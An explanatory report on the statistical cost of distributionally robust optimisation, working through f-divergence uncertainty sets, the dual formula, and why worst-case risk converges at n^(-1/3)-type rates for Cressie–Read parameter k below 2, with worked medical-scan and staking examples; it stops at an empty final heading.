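# The statistical cost of distributional robustness: does worst-case learning converge more slowly than average-loss minimisation?

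## What does it mean for robustness to cost convergence rate?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model, or makes any other decision from data, so that it performs acceptably under every probability distribution close to the one that produced the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, but a model with a low average loss can still do badly when the mix of cases changes. Even without such a change, it can do badly on a small group of people whose cases hardly affect the average. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. The versions common in machine learning date from the 2010s and consider all distributions within a given distance of a reference distribution, usually the sample itself.

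Distributional robustness may require more data. For some sets of distributions, as the target error shrinks, the number of samples needed grows faster for robust learning than for average-loss training. For others, robust learning needs a fixed multiple of the samples that average-loss training needs, or no extra samples. A small example introduces most of the definitions needed to distinguish these cases.

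### Average risk and worst-case risk

Suppose a program reads medical scans and marks each patient "refer" or "do not refer". The training scans come from one hospital, and the program is wrong for 10% of that hospital's patients. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, the program's average risk, meaning its expected loss under the distribution P that produced the data, is 0.10.

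Another hospital will have a different mix of patients. An uncertainty set is the collection of distributions Q to guard against, and the worst-case risk is the program's largest expected loss over that set. One common way to build the set starts from the density ratio L = dQ/dP, which records how much more or less common each kind of case becomes. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of this ratio, with f(1) = 0:

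D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)].

The uncertainty set then contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ.

Suppose f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the chi-square divergence, and ρ = 0.5. Making the misread scans four times as common and the others two thirds as common raises the error rate from 10% to 40%. The divergence is then 0.1 × 9/2 + 0.9 × (1/9)/2 = 0.5, which equals the radius, and no other reweighting within the radius raises the error rate further. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, prove that an error rate p becomes p + √(2ρp(1 − p)) in the worst case, until p reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ). From there on the worst-case risk is 1, which at this radius happens once a program errs on half its patients.

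Sets of this type only reweight cases that already occur. If the first hospital never uses a certain scanner, scans from it have probability zero under P and under every Q in the set.

### The Cressie–Read family and the dual formula

Most rate results for f-divergences concern the Cressie–Read family, which has one parameter k:

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Setting k = 2 gives the chi-square divergence above, and the limit k = 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, f(t) = t log t − t + 1. For large t, f grows like t^k, so a small k only mildly penalises making rare cases much more common. The uncertainty set is therefore larger when k is smaller. The table applies the same radius, 0.5, to the scan program with its 10% error rate. It also lists the conjugate exponent k* = k/(k − 1), on which the convergence rate depends.

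| k | Divergence | k* | Worst-case risk at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit 1 | Kullback–Leibler | infinite | 49.5% |
| 1.5 | – | 3 | 44.5% |
| 2 | chi-square | 2 | 40.0% |
| 4 | – | 4/3 | 28.5% |

Kuhn and colleagues define the chi-square divergence without the factor 1/2 used here, so a radius of 0.5 in this report corresponds to a radius of 1 in their survey.

The exponent k* comes from a short calculation. For this family, the condition that the divergence is at most ρ is the same as the condition

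(E_P[L^k])^(1/k) ≤ c_k(ρ), where c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

Pick any number η. Since L averages to 1 under P, the expected loss under Q equals η + E_P[L(loss − η)]. Replacing loss − η by its positive part, (loss − η)_+, can only raise this. Hölder's inequality then bounds the expectation of the product by the k-th order size of L, which is at most c_k(ρ), times the k*-th order size of (loss − η)_+. Every η thus gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Duchi and Namkoong (2021), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

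worst-case risk = inf over η of { c_k(ρ) (E_P[(loss − η)_+^(k*)])^(1/k*) + η }.

This dual formula turns a search over distributions into a search over one number, the threshold η. Only losses above η count, and their excess over η is raised to the power k*. With k = 1.5, the worst-case risk therefore depends on an average of cubed excesses. For the scan program at k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, c_k(ρ) is √2 and the best threshold is −0.2, which gives √2 × √0.18 − 0.2 = 0.4, as before. This threshold is below both possible losses, so the correctly read scans still contribute. At ρ = 4.5 the threshold reaches 0, those scans no longer contribute, and the worst-case risk is 1.

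Letting k grow leads to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. Hold c_k(ρ) at a value 1/α while k goes to infinity. (The radius has to grow along with k for this, because at a fixed radius c_k(ρ) falls to 1 and the set shrinks back to P.) In the limit k* is 1, the density ratio can be anything up to 1/α, and the formula becomes

CVaR_α = inf over η of { E_P[(loss − η)_+]/α + η }.

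CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Duchi and Namkoong describe it as the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. For the scan program with α = 0.25, the worst 25 patients in every 100 include all 10 errors, so CVaR is 10/25 = 0.4.

### Learning from a sample

A learner has n cases sampled from an unknown distribution P and a class of candidate models. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the sample. The plug-in robust learner uses the sample in place of P and chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all reweightings of the n cases within radius ρ.

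Statisticians judge either learner by its excess risk, which is the risk of the model it chose minus the lowest risk in the class. Both terms use the same kind of risk, either average or worst-case. Suppose the best scan program in the class errs on 10% of patients and the learned one errs on 12%. The excess average risk is 2 percentage points. At k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the two programs' worst-case risks are 40% and 44.5%, so the excess worst-case risk is 4.5 points.

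The convergence rate describes how the excess risk falls as the number of samples n grows. Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to bring the excess risk below a target ε. A rate of n^(-1/2) corresponds to a sample complexity of order 1/ε², and a rate of n^(-1/3) to one of order 1/ε³. Cutting the excess risk to a tenth therefore takes 100 times the data at n^(-1/2) and 1,000 times at n^(-1/3).

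A minimax rate is the best rate that any method can guarantee over all data distributions in a stated class. Establishing one takes two proofs. The upper bound shows that some method attains the rate on every distribution in the class. The lower bound shows that no method can beat the rate on every distribution in the class. The rate therefore describes the hardest distribution in the class, which may be nothing like the data in a given application.

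### The benchmark that ERM sets

The n^(-1/2) rate appears even when estimating one fixed average. An error rate of 10%, estimated from 900 scans, has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and halving that takes 3,600 scans. More generally, Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, states that if losses lie between −B and B, about B²/ε² samples suffice to estimate their mean to within ε, whatever the distribution. Li then shows that neither the 1/ε² count nor its independence from the distribution is guaranteed when estimating a worst-case mean.

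The argument needs one more step for ERM, which van der Laan (2026) sets out in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*. The model ERM chooses has an average loss on the sample no higher than that of the best model in the class, so its true excess risk r cannot exceed the sampling error in the measured difference between the two models' losses. That error is about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference. If σ stays constant, r falls as n^(-1/2).

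Often σ shrinks too, because two models with nearly the same risk tend to have nearly the same losses. The Bernstein condition makes this precise by requiring σ² ≤ c·r for some constant c. Then r is at most about √(c·r/n), and solving for r gives c/n. Squared loss over a convex class of models meets the condition because the loss is curved. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) notes that the condition also holds for bounded non-negative losses when the best model has zero loss, and *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (van Erven and colleagues, 2015) connects it with classification problems that have little label noise. This calculation ignores the chosen model's dependence on the data. To account for it, a full proof has to control the sampling error over the whole class at once, and for very rich classes this rules out a rate of 1/n.

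The two benchmarks are clearest in classification. They depend on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, and on the permitted probability of failure δ. As Aigner-Horev and colleagues recall, average-risk learning takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples in general and (d + log(1/δ))/ε when some classifier in the class makes no errors. The choice of benchmark matters because a robust learner that converges at n^(-1/2) is as fast as the general benchmark but much slower than ERM on a problem where ERM attains 1/n.

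### A slower rate or a larger constant

Robustness slows the convergence rate only when it changes the exponent of ε in the number of samples needed. Suppose ERM needs 1/ε² samples to reach accuracy ε, one robust learner needs 5/ε² and another needs 1/ε³. At ε = 0.1 they need 100, 500 and 1,000 samples, and at ε = 0.01 they need 10,000, 50,000 and 1,000,000. The first robust learner needs five times as much data as ERM at every accuracy, so its rate is the same. The second needs 10 times as much at ε = 0.1 and 100 times as much at ε = 0.01, so its rate is slower. At realistic sample sizes, though, a large constant can hurt just as much as a slower rate.

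For the scan program, robustness multiplies the number of scans needed by a constant factor. Near an error rate of 10%, an uncertainty of 1 point about the ordinary error becomes about 2.3 points about the worst-case error (again at k = 2 and ρ = 0.5). Matching the old precision takes a little over five times as many scans (2.3²), whatever that precision is. The multiplier on uncertainty grows as the error rate falls, to about 5.9 at 1% and about 51 at 0.01%, with no upper limit as the error rate goes to zero. Sampling error shrinks at the same time, because rare errors vary less in absolute terms. Whether the convergence rate keeps the same exponent depends on which effect is stronger, and that depends on k.

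### Three comparisons

The cost of robustness can mean quite different things, because there are two learners and two risks. Take an example with only two candidate programs, where the loss on each scan is now the hours of extra work it causes. Program A causes one hour of work for every patient. Program B causes none for 90 patients in 100 and nine hours for each of the rest. B has the lower average risk, 0.9 hours against 1. A constant loss stays the same under any reweighting, so A's worst-case risk is also 1. B's is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, where 0.4 is the largest share that reweighting can give to the nine-hour patients. With enough data, ERM selects B and the robust learner selects A.

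One comparison is between the robust learner's excess worst-case risk and ERM's excess average risk. Each learner is judged on its own objective, both excesses go to zero, and the only question is how quickly. Most claims that DRO converges more slowly rest on this comparison, including Duchi and Namkoong's finding that the guaranteed rate is slower than n^(-1/2) when k is less than 2. The comparison measures how hard each objective is to minimise, and it gives no reason to prefer one learner to the other.

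Someone who cares about worst-case risk should judge both learners by it. In the example, ERM's excess worst-case risk tends to 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 hours, rather than zero, as the sample grows. But ERM can also do well by this standard. With the zero-one loss of the first example, the worst-case risk never falls when the ordinary error rises, so, as Aigner-Horev and colleagues note, the model that ERM picks also minimises the worst-case risk on the sample. Minimising worst-case risk may then take many more samples than minimising average risk, but the robust learner has no disadvantage against ERM because both are judged by worst-case risk.

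When both learners are judged by average risk, the robust learner ends up with program A and stays permanently 0.1 hours above the best average. This is a loss of accuracy, unrelated to convergence speed. Duchi and Namkoong saw this trade-off between average loss and robustness in simulations. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points with 10% of the labels flipped, using ρ = 0.5 and k of 1.5, 2 and 4. The robust classifiers had a higher average loss than ERM on the original distribution. The order reversed as the researchers rotated the true decision boundary away from its training position, and under large shifts the most robust setting, k = 1.5, did best.

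### Fixed and shrinking radius

So far the radius has been 0.5 for every sample size. A fixed radius represents a real difference between the training data and the setting where the model is used, such as a new hospital with different patients. Collecting more scans at the old hospital does not remove that difference. Duchi and Namkoong regard a general theory of how to choose f and ρ as an open problem.

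With a radius of ρ/n, the same computation instead guards against chance variation in which scans were sampled. Suppose the program misreads 90 of 900 sampled scans and ρ = 2, so the radius is 2/900. The chi-square formula gives 0.10 + √(2 × (2/900) × 0.09) = 0.12, which is the measured error plus two standard errors, an ordinary upper confidence limit for the average risk. As n grows, this limit approaches the average risk, whereas at a fixed radius of 0.5 the worst-case risk stays near 40%. According to Kuhn and colleagues, with the right constant, intervals built this way cover the best attainable average risk with exactly the intended probability in the limit of large samples.

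Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out the critical speed of shrinking that lies between these two cases. For f-divergences, a small radius raises the risk by an amount proportional to the radius's square root. Sampling error is of order n^(-1/2), so the two balance when the radius is of order 1/n. If the radius shrinks faster than that, DRO behaves like ERM. At the critical speed, DRO adds a bias of about the size of the sampling noise, which acts as a regulariser (a penalty that steers the learner away from some models). If the radius shrinks more slowly, the effect of the uncertainty set's shape outweighs the noise. For the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, the critical radius is of order n^(-1/2), because the effect on the risk is proportional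 to the radius itself. A learner whose uncertainty set shrinks to nothing still aims for low average risk, so the fair comparison is with ERM on that risk.

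## Why can rare losses make a worst-case risk hard to estimate?

For the scan program, rarer mistakes meant a larger multiplier on uncertainty but a smaller sampling error. The simplest way to see which effect is stronger is to take a fixed model whose loss is M with probability p and 0 otherwise, and estimate its worst-case risk from n observed losses.

### How common a rare loss can become

Let q(p) be the largest probability that any distribution in the uncertainty set gives to the loss M. The average risk is Mp and the worst-case risk is M·q(p).

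Finding q(p) looks like a search over every possible density ratio, but two numbers are enough. Take any Q in the set, and replace its density ratio by the ratio's average over the cases with loss M and by its average over all other cases. This leaves the probability of the loss unchanged. Because f is convex, it cannot raise the divergence either, as Aigner-Horev and colleagues show with Jensen's inequality. If the loss has probability q under Q, the two averages are q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p). So q(p) is the largest q between p and 1 for which

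p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

For the Cressie–Read family this condition becomes

q^k / p^(k−1) + (1 − q)^k / (1 − p)^(k−1) ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

Neither term on the left is negative, so q^k is at most (1 + k(k − 1)ρ) p^(k−1), and q must go to zero along with p. When both are small, the term with 1 − q is close to 1 and cancels the 1 on the right. That leaves q^k / p^(k−1) ≈ k(k − 1)ρ. Since (k − 1)/k = 1/k*, taking the k-th root gives

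q(p) ≈ (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) p^(1/k*).

The exponent 1/k* is below 1, so q(p) falls proportionally more slowly than p. At k = 3/2, where k* = 3, halving p halves the average risk but lowers the worst-case risk by only about a fifth.

The fall is slow because a fixed radius ρ lets the probability of a rarer loss be multiplied by a larger factor. Making the loss t times as common, for large t, adds about p·t^k/(k(k − 1)) to the divergence. The factor p appears because the divergence is an average under P, which produces the loss with probability p. The same t therefore adds less to the divergence when the loss is rarer.

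### One case in a million

When k = 3/2, ρ = 1, M = 1 and p = 1/n, with a sample of n = 1,000,000, the average risk is 0.000001. The approximation gives a worst-case risk of 0.75^(2/3) × 0.01 = 0.00825, and solving the condition exactly gives 0.00835. The worst distribution in the set therefore makes the loss more than 8,000 times as common.

If each of n = 1,000,000 cases has a 1/n chance of a loss, the chance that the sample contains no losses is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37. The plug-in estimate only reweights observed cases, so it is then 0, and its error is the entire worst-case risk of 0.0083. With exactly one loss (also probability 0.37), the estimate is exactly right. With two losses (probability 0.18), it is 0.0105, which is 0.0022 too high.

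An average is much easier to estimate. A loss between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the average of a million losses has a standard error of at most 0.0005, whatever the distribution. A sample of that size can miss a worst-case risk about 17 times as large as this bound. The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and values of k, with ρ = 1, M = 1 and p = 1/n.

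| n | Worst-case risk, k = 1.5 | Worst-case risk, k = 2 | Worst-case risk, k = 4 | Largest standard error of an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.0019 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0083 | 0.0014 | 0.00006 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.00014 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 |

At k = 1.5, the unseen risk is 8 times the standard error for the smallest sample and 36 times for the largest. At k = 2, the ratio stays at about 2.8. At k = 4, the unseen risk is below the standard error even for the smallest sample, and the ratio shrinks as n grows.

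### Le Cam's two-point method

The plug-in estimate fails, but another estimator might do better, perhaps by adding a safety margin whenever the sample contains no losses. Ruling that out requires an argument that covers every possible estimator, and the usual tool is Le Cam's method.

Suppose two distributions, P0 and P1, have worst-case risks that differ by 2δ. A statistician sees n cases drawn from one of them and has to guess which one it was. *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026) applies this method to causal effects in a two-step proof.

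A statistician can use an estimator of the worst-case risk to guess which of two distributions produced the data, by naming the one whose worst-case risk is closer to the estimate. This guess can be wrong only if the estimate is off by at least δ, so if the estimator is nearly always accurate to within δ, the guess is nearly always right.

The other step limits how good any guess can be. Total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A guessing rule amounts to a set A of samples for which the statistician names P1. The probability of a wrong guess is P0(A) if P0 is true and 1 − P1(A) if P1 is true. These add up to 1 − (P1(A) − P0(A)), which is at least 1 − TV, so at least one of them is no smaller than (1 − TV)/2. Putting the steps together, every estimator satisfies

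probability of an error of at least δ ≥ (1 − TV)/2

under at least one of the two distributions, where TV is the distance between their samples of size n. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) uses the same bound with two whole families of distributions in place of P0 and P1.

Two distributions can have very different worst-case risks but produce samples that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the probability p of the rare loss is 0 under P0 and 1/n under P1. The worst-case risk is 0 under P0, because reweighting cannot create a loss that has probability zero, and M·q(1/n) under P1. A sample from P0 always consists of zeros, and a sample from P1 does so with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The total variation distance between the two sample distributions is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.63. Hence, under at least one of the two distributions, every estimator has an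 error of at least M·q(1/n)/2 with probability at least 0.18. In the example with a million cases, that error is 0.0042. Since q(1/n) is of order n^(-1/k*), no estimator can guarantee a faster rate.

Adding a safety margin therefore cannot fix the estimate. Any estimate from a sample of a million zeros is at least 0.0042 away from at least one of 0 and 0.0083, and the sample doesn't show which value is correct.

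Choosing p = 1/n keeps the difference in worst-case risk large while leaving the two distributions hard to tell apart. With p = 10/n the difference would be about twice as large, but fewer than 1 sample in 20,000 would lack the rare loss, so the statistician could almost always distinguish the distributions. With p = 1/(100n) about 99% of samples would look the same under both distributions, but the difference would be 4.6 times smaller. Other choices of order 1/n give the same rate with different constants. For example, Li allows n up to 1/(2p) and obtains an error probability of at least 1/4.

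The result also holds when the rare loss is possible under both distributions. Let its probability be 1/n under one and 2/n under the other. In the example, the worst-case risks are then 0.0083 and 0.0105. The total variation distance between the samples is about 0.33, so every estimator is off by at least 0.0011 with probability at least 0.33 under at least one of the distributions. The constant is smaller than when the loss is impossible under one distribution, but the rate is still n^(-1/3).

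### The lower bound with both terms

Duchi and Namkoong turn this reasoning into a theorem for every k above 1. They consider all distributions on the two losses 0 and M, and measure an estimator by its expected error on the distribution where that error is largest. Let p_k = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k−1)), which is the probability at which q(p) reaches 1. With their constants simplified, the theorem states that for large n no estimator's expected error is below M times the larger of

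(1/(8k*)) √((1 − p_k)/(8 p_k n))

and

(1/8) (k(k − 1)ρ/2)^(1/k) (4n)^(−1/k*).

The n^(-1/k*) term comes from the pair of distributions already described, with p = 0 and p = 1/(4n). The n^(-1/2) term comes from two distributions in which the loss is common, with p slightly above p_k in one and slightly below it in the other. The gap between these two probabilities is of order n^(-1/2), so a sample of size n cannot reliably separate them, just as 100 tosses cannot reliably distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 52% of the time. The worst-case risk is exactly M when p is above p_k, and when p is below p_k it is smaller than M by at least a fixed multiple of the distance to p_k. The two worst-case risks therefore differ by an amount of order n^(-1/2).

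For large n, the term with the smaller exponent is larger. The rare-loss term's exponent, 1/k* = 1 − 1/k, is below 1/2 exactly when k is below 2, so the rare-loss term is larger in that range. At k = 2 both terms are of order n^(-1/2). Above k = 2 the rare-loss term falls faster, so the n^(-1/2) term determines the bound. In the million-case example, the rare-loss term gives a bound of about 0.0004 and the other term gives about 0.00002. Both are much lower than the actual errors of the plug-in estimate because the proof loses constant factors at several steps.

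The change at k = 2 also follows from the competition between amplification and sampling error. Suppose the loss has a small probability p, but not so small that the sample is likely to miss it. The observed frequency then differs from p by about √(p/n). Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, when p is small compared with ρ, the slope of q(p) is of order (ρ/p)^(1/k). The error in the worst-case risk is roughly the product,

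ρ^(1/k) n^(−1/2) p^(1/2 − 1/k).

For k below 2 the exponent of p is negative, so rarer losses cause larger errors until p is about 1/n, where the product is ρ^(1/k) n^(−1/k*). At k = 2, which gives the chi-square set, the growth of the multiplier cancels the shrinking of the sampling error as p falls. The probability p therefore drops out, and rare and common losses contribute errors of the same order. For k above 2 the exponent is positive, and common losses cause the largest errors.

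These lower bounds are nearly the best possible. For a single model with losses between 0 and M, Duchi and Namkoong show that the plug-in estimate has error of order n^(-1/2) when k is at least 2 and n^(-1/k*) when k is below 2, apart from a logarithmic factor. Li uses a different method and reaches the same conclusion, with a sample complexity of order (M/ε)^max(2, k*) up to logarithms.

At k = 3/2 and ρ = 1, a loss of 1 that occurs once in about 585,000 cases is enough to make the worst-case risk 0.01, and one that occurs once in about 565 million cases is enough to make it 0.001. A sample has to be roughly that large before such a loss is likely to appear in it. By contrast, estimating the average loss takes at most 2,500 cases for a standard error of 0.01 and 250,000 for a standard error of 0.001.

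Duchi and Namkoong prove a lower bound of order n^(-1/k*) for any divergence whose f(t) is at most a constant times t^k for large t, not only for the Cressie–Read family. The density ratio of the rare loss, q/p, becomes very large, so the growth of f at large values controls how common the loss can become. Divergences that grow more slowly than any power above 1, such as Kullback–Leibler and total variation, make the worst-case risk even harder to estimate.

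### Worst-case risk as a high moment

The dual formula also shows this difficulty. Setting the threshold η to 0 bounds the worst-case risk by c_k(ρ) times the k*-th root of the average of loss^(k*). For the rare loss, that average is M^(k*) p and its root is M p^(1/k*), which depends on p in the same way as q(p). In the million-case example this bound is 0.0145, and the best threshold, about −0.011, lowers it to the exact value of 0.0083. Estimating the worst-case risk at k = 3/2 is therefore much like estimating the cube root of the average cubed loss.

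The difficulty comes from taking the cube root, not from averaging the cubes. When the loss is between 0 and 1, so is its cube, and a sample average of cubes has the usual error of order n^(-1/2) or less. In the example, the average cubed loss is 0.000001 and its sampling error is also about 0.000001. But the cube root is infinitely steep at zero, so an error of one millionth there becomes an error of about one hundredth. At k = 2, where k* is also 2, the square root turns one millionth into only one thousandth, which is no worse than the usual n^(-1/2).

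Duchi and Namkoong trace the slow rate to the difficulty of estimating high moments of the loss. For k* above 2, n^(-1/k*) is the minimax rate for estimating the k*-th root of the k*-th moment of a bounded loss. As k decreases, k* increases, and higher moments depend more heavily on rare losses that a sample may not contain.

### Conditions for the slow rate

The slow rate requires k below 2, a radius that stays fixed as n grows, and a class of distributions that includes large losses with probabilities of order 1/n. The hard distribution changes with the sample size, so the large loss occurs once in a million cases when n is a million and once in a billion when n is a billion. If the probability p of the large loss stays fixed while n grows, a large enough sample will contain many such losses, and the two-point argument no longer applies.

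Outside knowledge can also rule out the hard pair. Suppose an engineer knows that a certain failure either never happens or has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If it can happen, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 cases is below 1 in 20,000, so an engineer who sees none can safely set its probability to zero. The theorem applies when nobody has such information. In practice, a sample without large losses cannot by itself justify a precise claim about worst-case risk at small k.

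The theorem is about estimating the risk of one fixed model, which is a separate task from choosing a model. A rare failure that affects every candidate model equally can make all their worst-case risks hard to estimate without making the best model harder to find. A lower bound for learning therefore needs two distributions that favour different models, not just two that give the same model different risks.

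## How fast can a distributionally robust learner learn?

A learner compares many models on the same sample, so learning could be harder than estimating the worst-case risk of one model. For bounded losses and a fixed radius, however, the rate in n is the same. Duchi and Namkoong prove that if every loss lies between 0 and M, the plug-in robust learner's excess worst-case risk is of order

n^(-1/max(k*, 2)),

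up to a logarithmic factor, provided the class of models is not too rich. They also prove that no learner can guarantee a faster rate. For k of at least 2 this is n^(-1/2), the general rate of ERM on average risk. For smaller k it is slower, and the extra data needed for a given improvement rises steeply.

| k | k* | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
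|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/3 | n^(-1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | n^(-1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 3/2 | 3 | n^(-1/3) | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| 5/4 | 5 | n^(-1/5) | 32 times as much | 100,000 times as much |

### One model at one threshold

The proof of the upper bound starts from the dual formula, which for a fixed threshold η is η plus c_k(ρ) times the k*-norm of the excess losses. The k*-norm is the k*-th root of the average k*-th power, and the plug-in learner estimates it from the sample. This estimate can be wrong because it varies randomly around its mean, and because that mean is lower than the true norm.

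Duchi and Namkoong bound the random variation with a concentration inequality for convex functions of independent, bounded observations. If moving the data by a Euclidean distance s changes the function by at most L·s, the function rarely strays from its mean by more than a few multiples of L times the range of the data. For data with a given range, the bound therefore depends on L.

Two changes to a sample whose excess losses are all 0 show how large L must be. Raising all n losses to a moves the data by a√n and the norm by a, a ratio of n^(-1/2). Raising only one loss to a moves the data by a and the norm by a·n^(-1/k*), a ratio of n^(-1/k*). Duchi and Namkoong show that no other change to the data gives a larger ratio, so L is n^(-1/max(k*, 2)). In a sample of a million with k* = 3, one rare loss can therefore move the norm by a hundredth of that loss's size.

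The bias has the same order. The root is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the sample norm is too low on average. For a loss that is 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, the true 3-norm is 0.01, but the 3-norm of a sample of a million cases averages about 0.0072.

To bound this shortfall, Duchi and Namkoong write the sample norm as the smallest value, over all positive γ, of

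A/(k* γ^(k* − 1)) + (1 − 1/k*)γ,

where A is the sample average of the k*-th powers. For a fixed γ the expression is linear in A, so it has no bias. They fix γ at the true norm, or at n^(-1/k*) if the true norm is smaller, and use convexity to bound how far the minimum can fall below the value at this γ. The shortfall is at most a constant times n^(-1/max(k*, 2)).

### From one threshold to a whole class of models

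The worst-case risk is a minimum over η, so the error has to be small at every relevant threshold at once. Only thresholds between −M/(c_k(ρ) − 1) and M matter. At η = M no loss exceeds the threshold and the formula equals M. At the lower end every excess loss is at least M/(c_k(ρ) − 1), which makes the formula at least M again. Since the formula is convex in η, its minimum lies between these points. Duchi and Namkoong place a fine grid of thresholds on this interval and require the bound to hold at every grid point, which adds a log n term. For one model, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(-t), the error in the plug-in worst-case risk is then at most

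10 M c_k(ρ)² max(c_k(ρ)/(c_k(ρ) − 1), 2) (1/k + √(t + 2 log n)) n^(-1/max(k*, 2)).

The theorem is useful for establishing the exponent, but its constants are too large to give a practical guarantee. With k = 3/2, ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and a failure probability of about 10%, the bound drops below 1, the largest possible error, only at about 180 million cases.

A covering argument extends the bound from one model to a class. Suppose there is a list of N models such that, for every model in the class, some model on the list has nearly the same loss on every possible case. Those two models then have nearly the same expected loss under every distribution, and so nearly the same worst-case risk. The bound therefore only has to hold for the N models on the list. The probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most N times the probability that it fails for a single model, and raising t by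 log N compensates for this factor.

If the worst-case risk estimated from the sample is within Δ of the true value for every model in the class, then a learner that picks the model with the lowest estimate gets a true worst-case risk at most 2Δ above the lowest in the class.

As an example, Duchi and Namkoong take models with d adjustable parameters whose loss is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the parameters changes the loss by at most L times as much. If the parameters lie in a region of diameter D, a list of about (1 + DL/ε)^d models covers the class to within ε. The logarithm of this number is of order d log n, so the excess worst-case risk is of order

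√(d log n) · n^(-1/max(k*, 2)).

The bound depends on the radius through the factor c_k(ρ)² max(c_k(ρ)/(c_k(ρ) − 1), 2). At k = 2 this factor is about 22 for ρ = 5, about 6.8 for ρ = 0.5 and about 104 for ρ = 0.01. Some growth at large radii is natural, because a larger uncertainty set is harder to guard against. The growth at small radii is an artefact of the proof, because as ρ goes to zero the uncertainty set shrinks to P and the problem becomes ordinary average-loss learning, which is no harder. Aigner-Horev and colleagues trace the artefact to the interval of thresholds, whose length goes to infinity as c_k(ρ) approaches 1.

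### Two distributions that call for different decisions

The lower bound for learning uses a simple decision problem. A learner picks a number θ between −M and M, and the loss is θx for an outcome x between −1 and 1. One can think of θ as a stake and x as the loss per unit staked, so a negative x is a gain.

The million-case example from the previous section, with k = 3/2 and ρ = 1, can be turned into such a problem. Under P1, every case brings a gain of 0.0042 per unit staked. Under P2, one case in a million, on average, instead brings a loss of 1 per unit. The best decision under P1 is to stake the full amount M, with a worst-case risk of −0.0042M. Under P2, reweighting can raise the probability of the large loss to 0.00835. Each unit staked then has a worst-case expected loss of 0.00835 − 0.99165 × 0.0042 ≈ 0.0042, so the best decision is to stake nothing.

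A learner who stakes a fraction s of M has an excess worst-case risk of (1 − s) × 0.0042M under P1 and s × 0.0042M under P2. These add up to 0.0042M, so every stake has an excess of at least 0.0021M under at least one of the distributions. (Negative stakes are worse.) A learner who reliably kept the excess below 0.0021M would therefore reveal which distribution the sample came from, because the stake would be above M/2 under P1 and below M/2 under P2. But a sample of a million cases contains only gains with probability 1 under P1, and it also contains only gains with probability 0.37 under P2. By Le Cam's argument, every learner has an excess of at least 0.0021M with probability at least 0.18 under at least one of the two distributions.

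The same problem is trivial when minimising average loss. Under both distributions, the average outcome is a gain of about 0.0042 per unit, so the full stake is best. ERM would choose anything else only if the sample contained more than 4,000 of the large losses, and the expected number is about one.

Duchi and Namkoong turn this reduction into a general tool. They define the separation between two distributions as the largest δ for which every decision within δ of the best under one distribution is at least δ from the best under the other. In the example the separation is 0.0021M. The expected excess risk of any learner is then at least

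(δ/2)(1 − TV)

under at least one distribution, where TV has the same meaning as before. For the Cressie–Read family, this gives a lower bound of M times the larger of a term of order n^(-1/2) and

(1/16) (k(k − 1)ρ/2)^(1/k) (4n)^(-1/k*)

for large n. The second expression is exactly half of the corresponding bound for estimating one model's risk, so having to choose a model does not change the exponent.

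The n^(-1/2) term again comes from two distributions, one that makes an event slightly more likely than p_k and one that makes it slightly less likely, where p_k is the smallest probability at which reweighting can make the event certain. Here the event is a tiny loss, and every other outcome is a gain of 1 per unit staked. If the loss has probability above p_k, reweighting can remove all the gains, so the best stake is zero. If its probability is below p_k, some gains always remain, and the best stake is M. The construction requires p_k < 1/2, which at k = 2 means a radius above 0.5.

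Two further lower bounds cover divergences outside the Cressie–Read family. If f is strictly convex at 1 and smooth at the density ratios used in the proof, no learner can guarantee a rate faster than n^(-1/2) over all bounded problems at a fixed radius, whether large or small. If f(t) is also at most m·t^k for large t, the excess risk is at least of order M(ρ/m)^(1/k) n^(-1/k*). Duchi and Namkoong prove the upper bound only for the Cressie–Read family and leave finite-sample guarantees for other divergences to future work.

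### Classes that covering numbers miss

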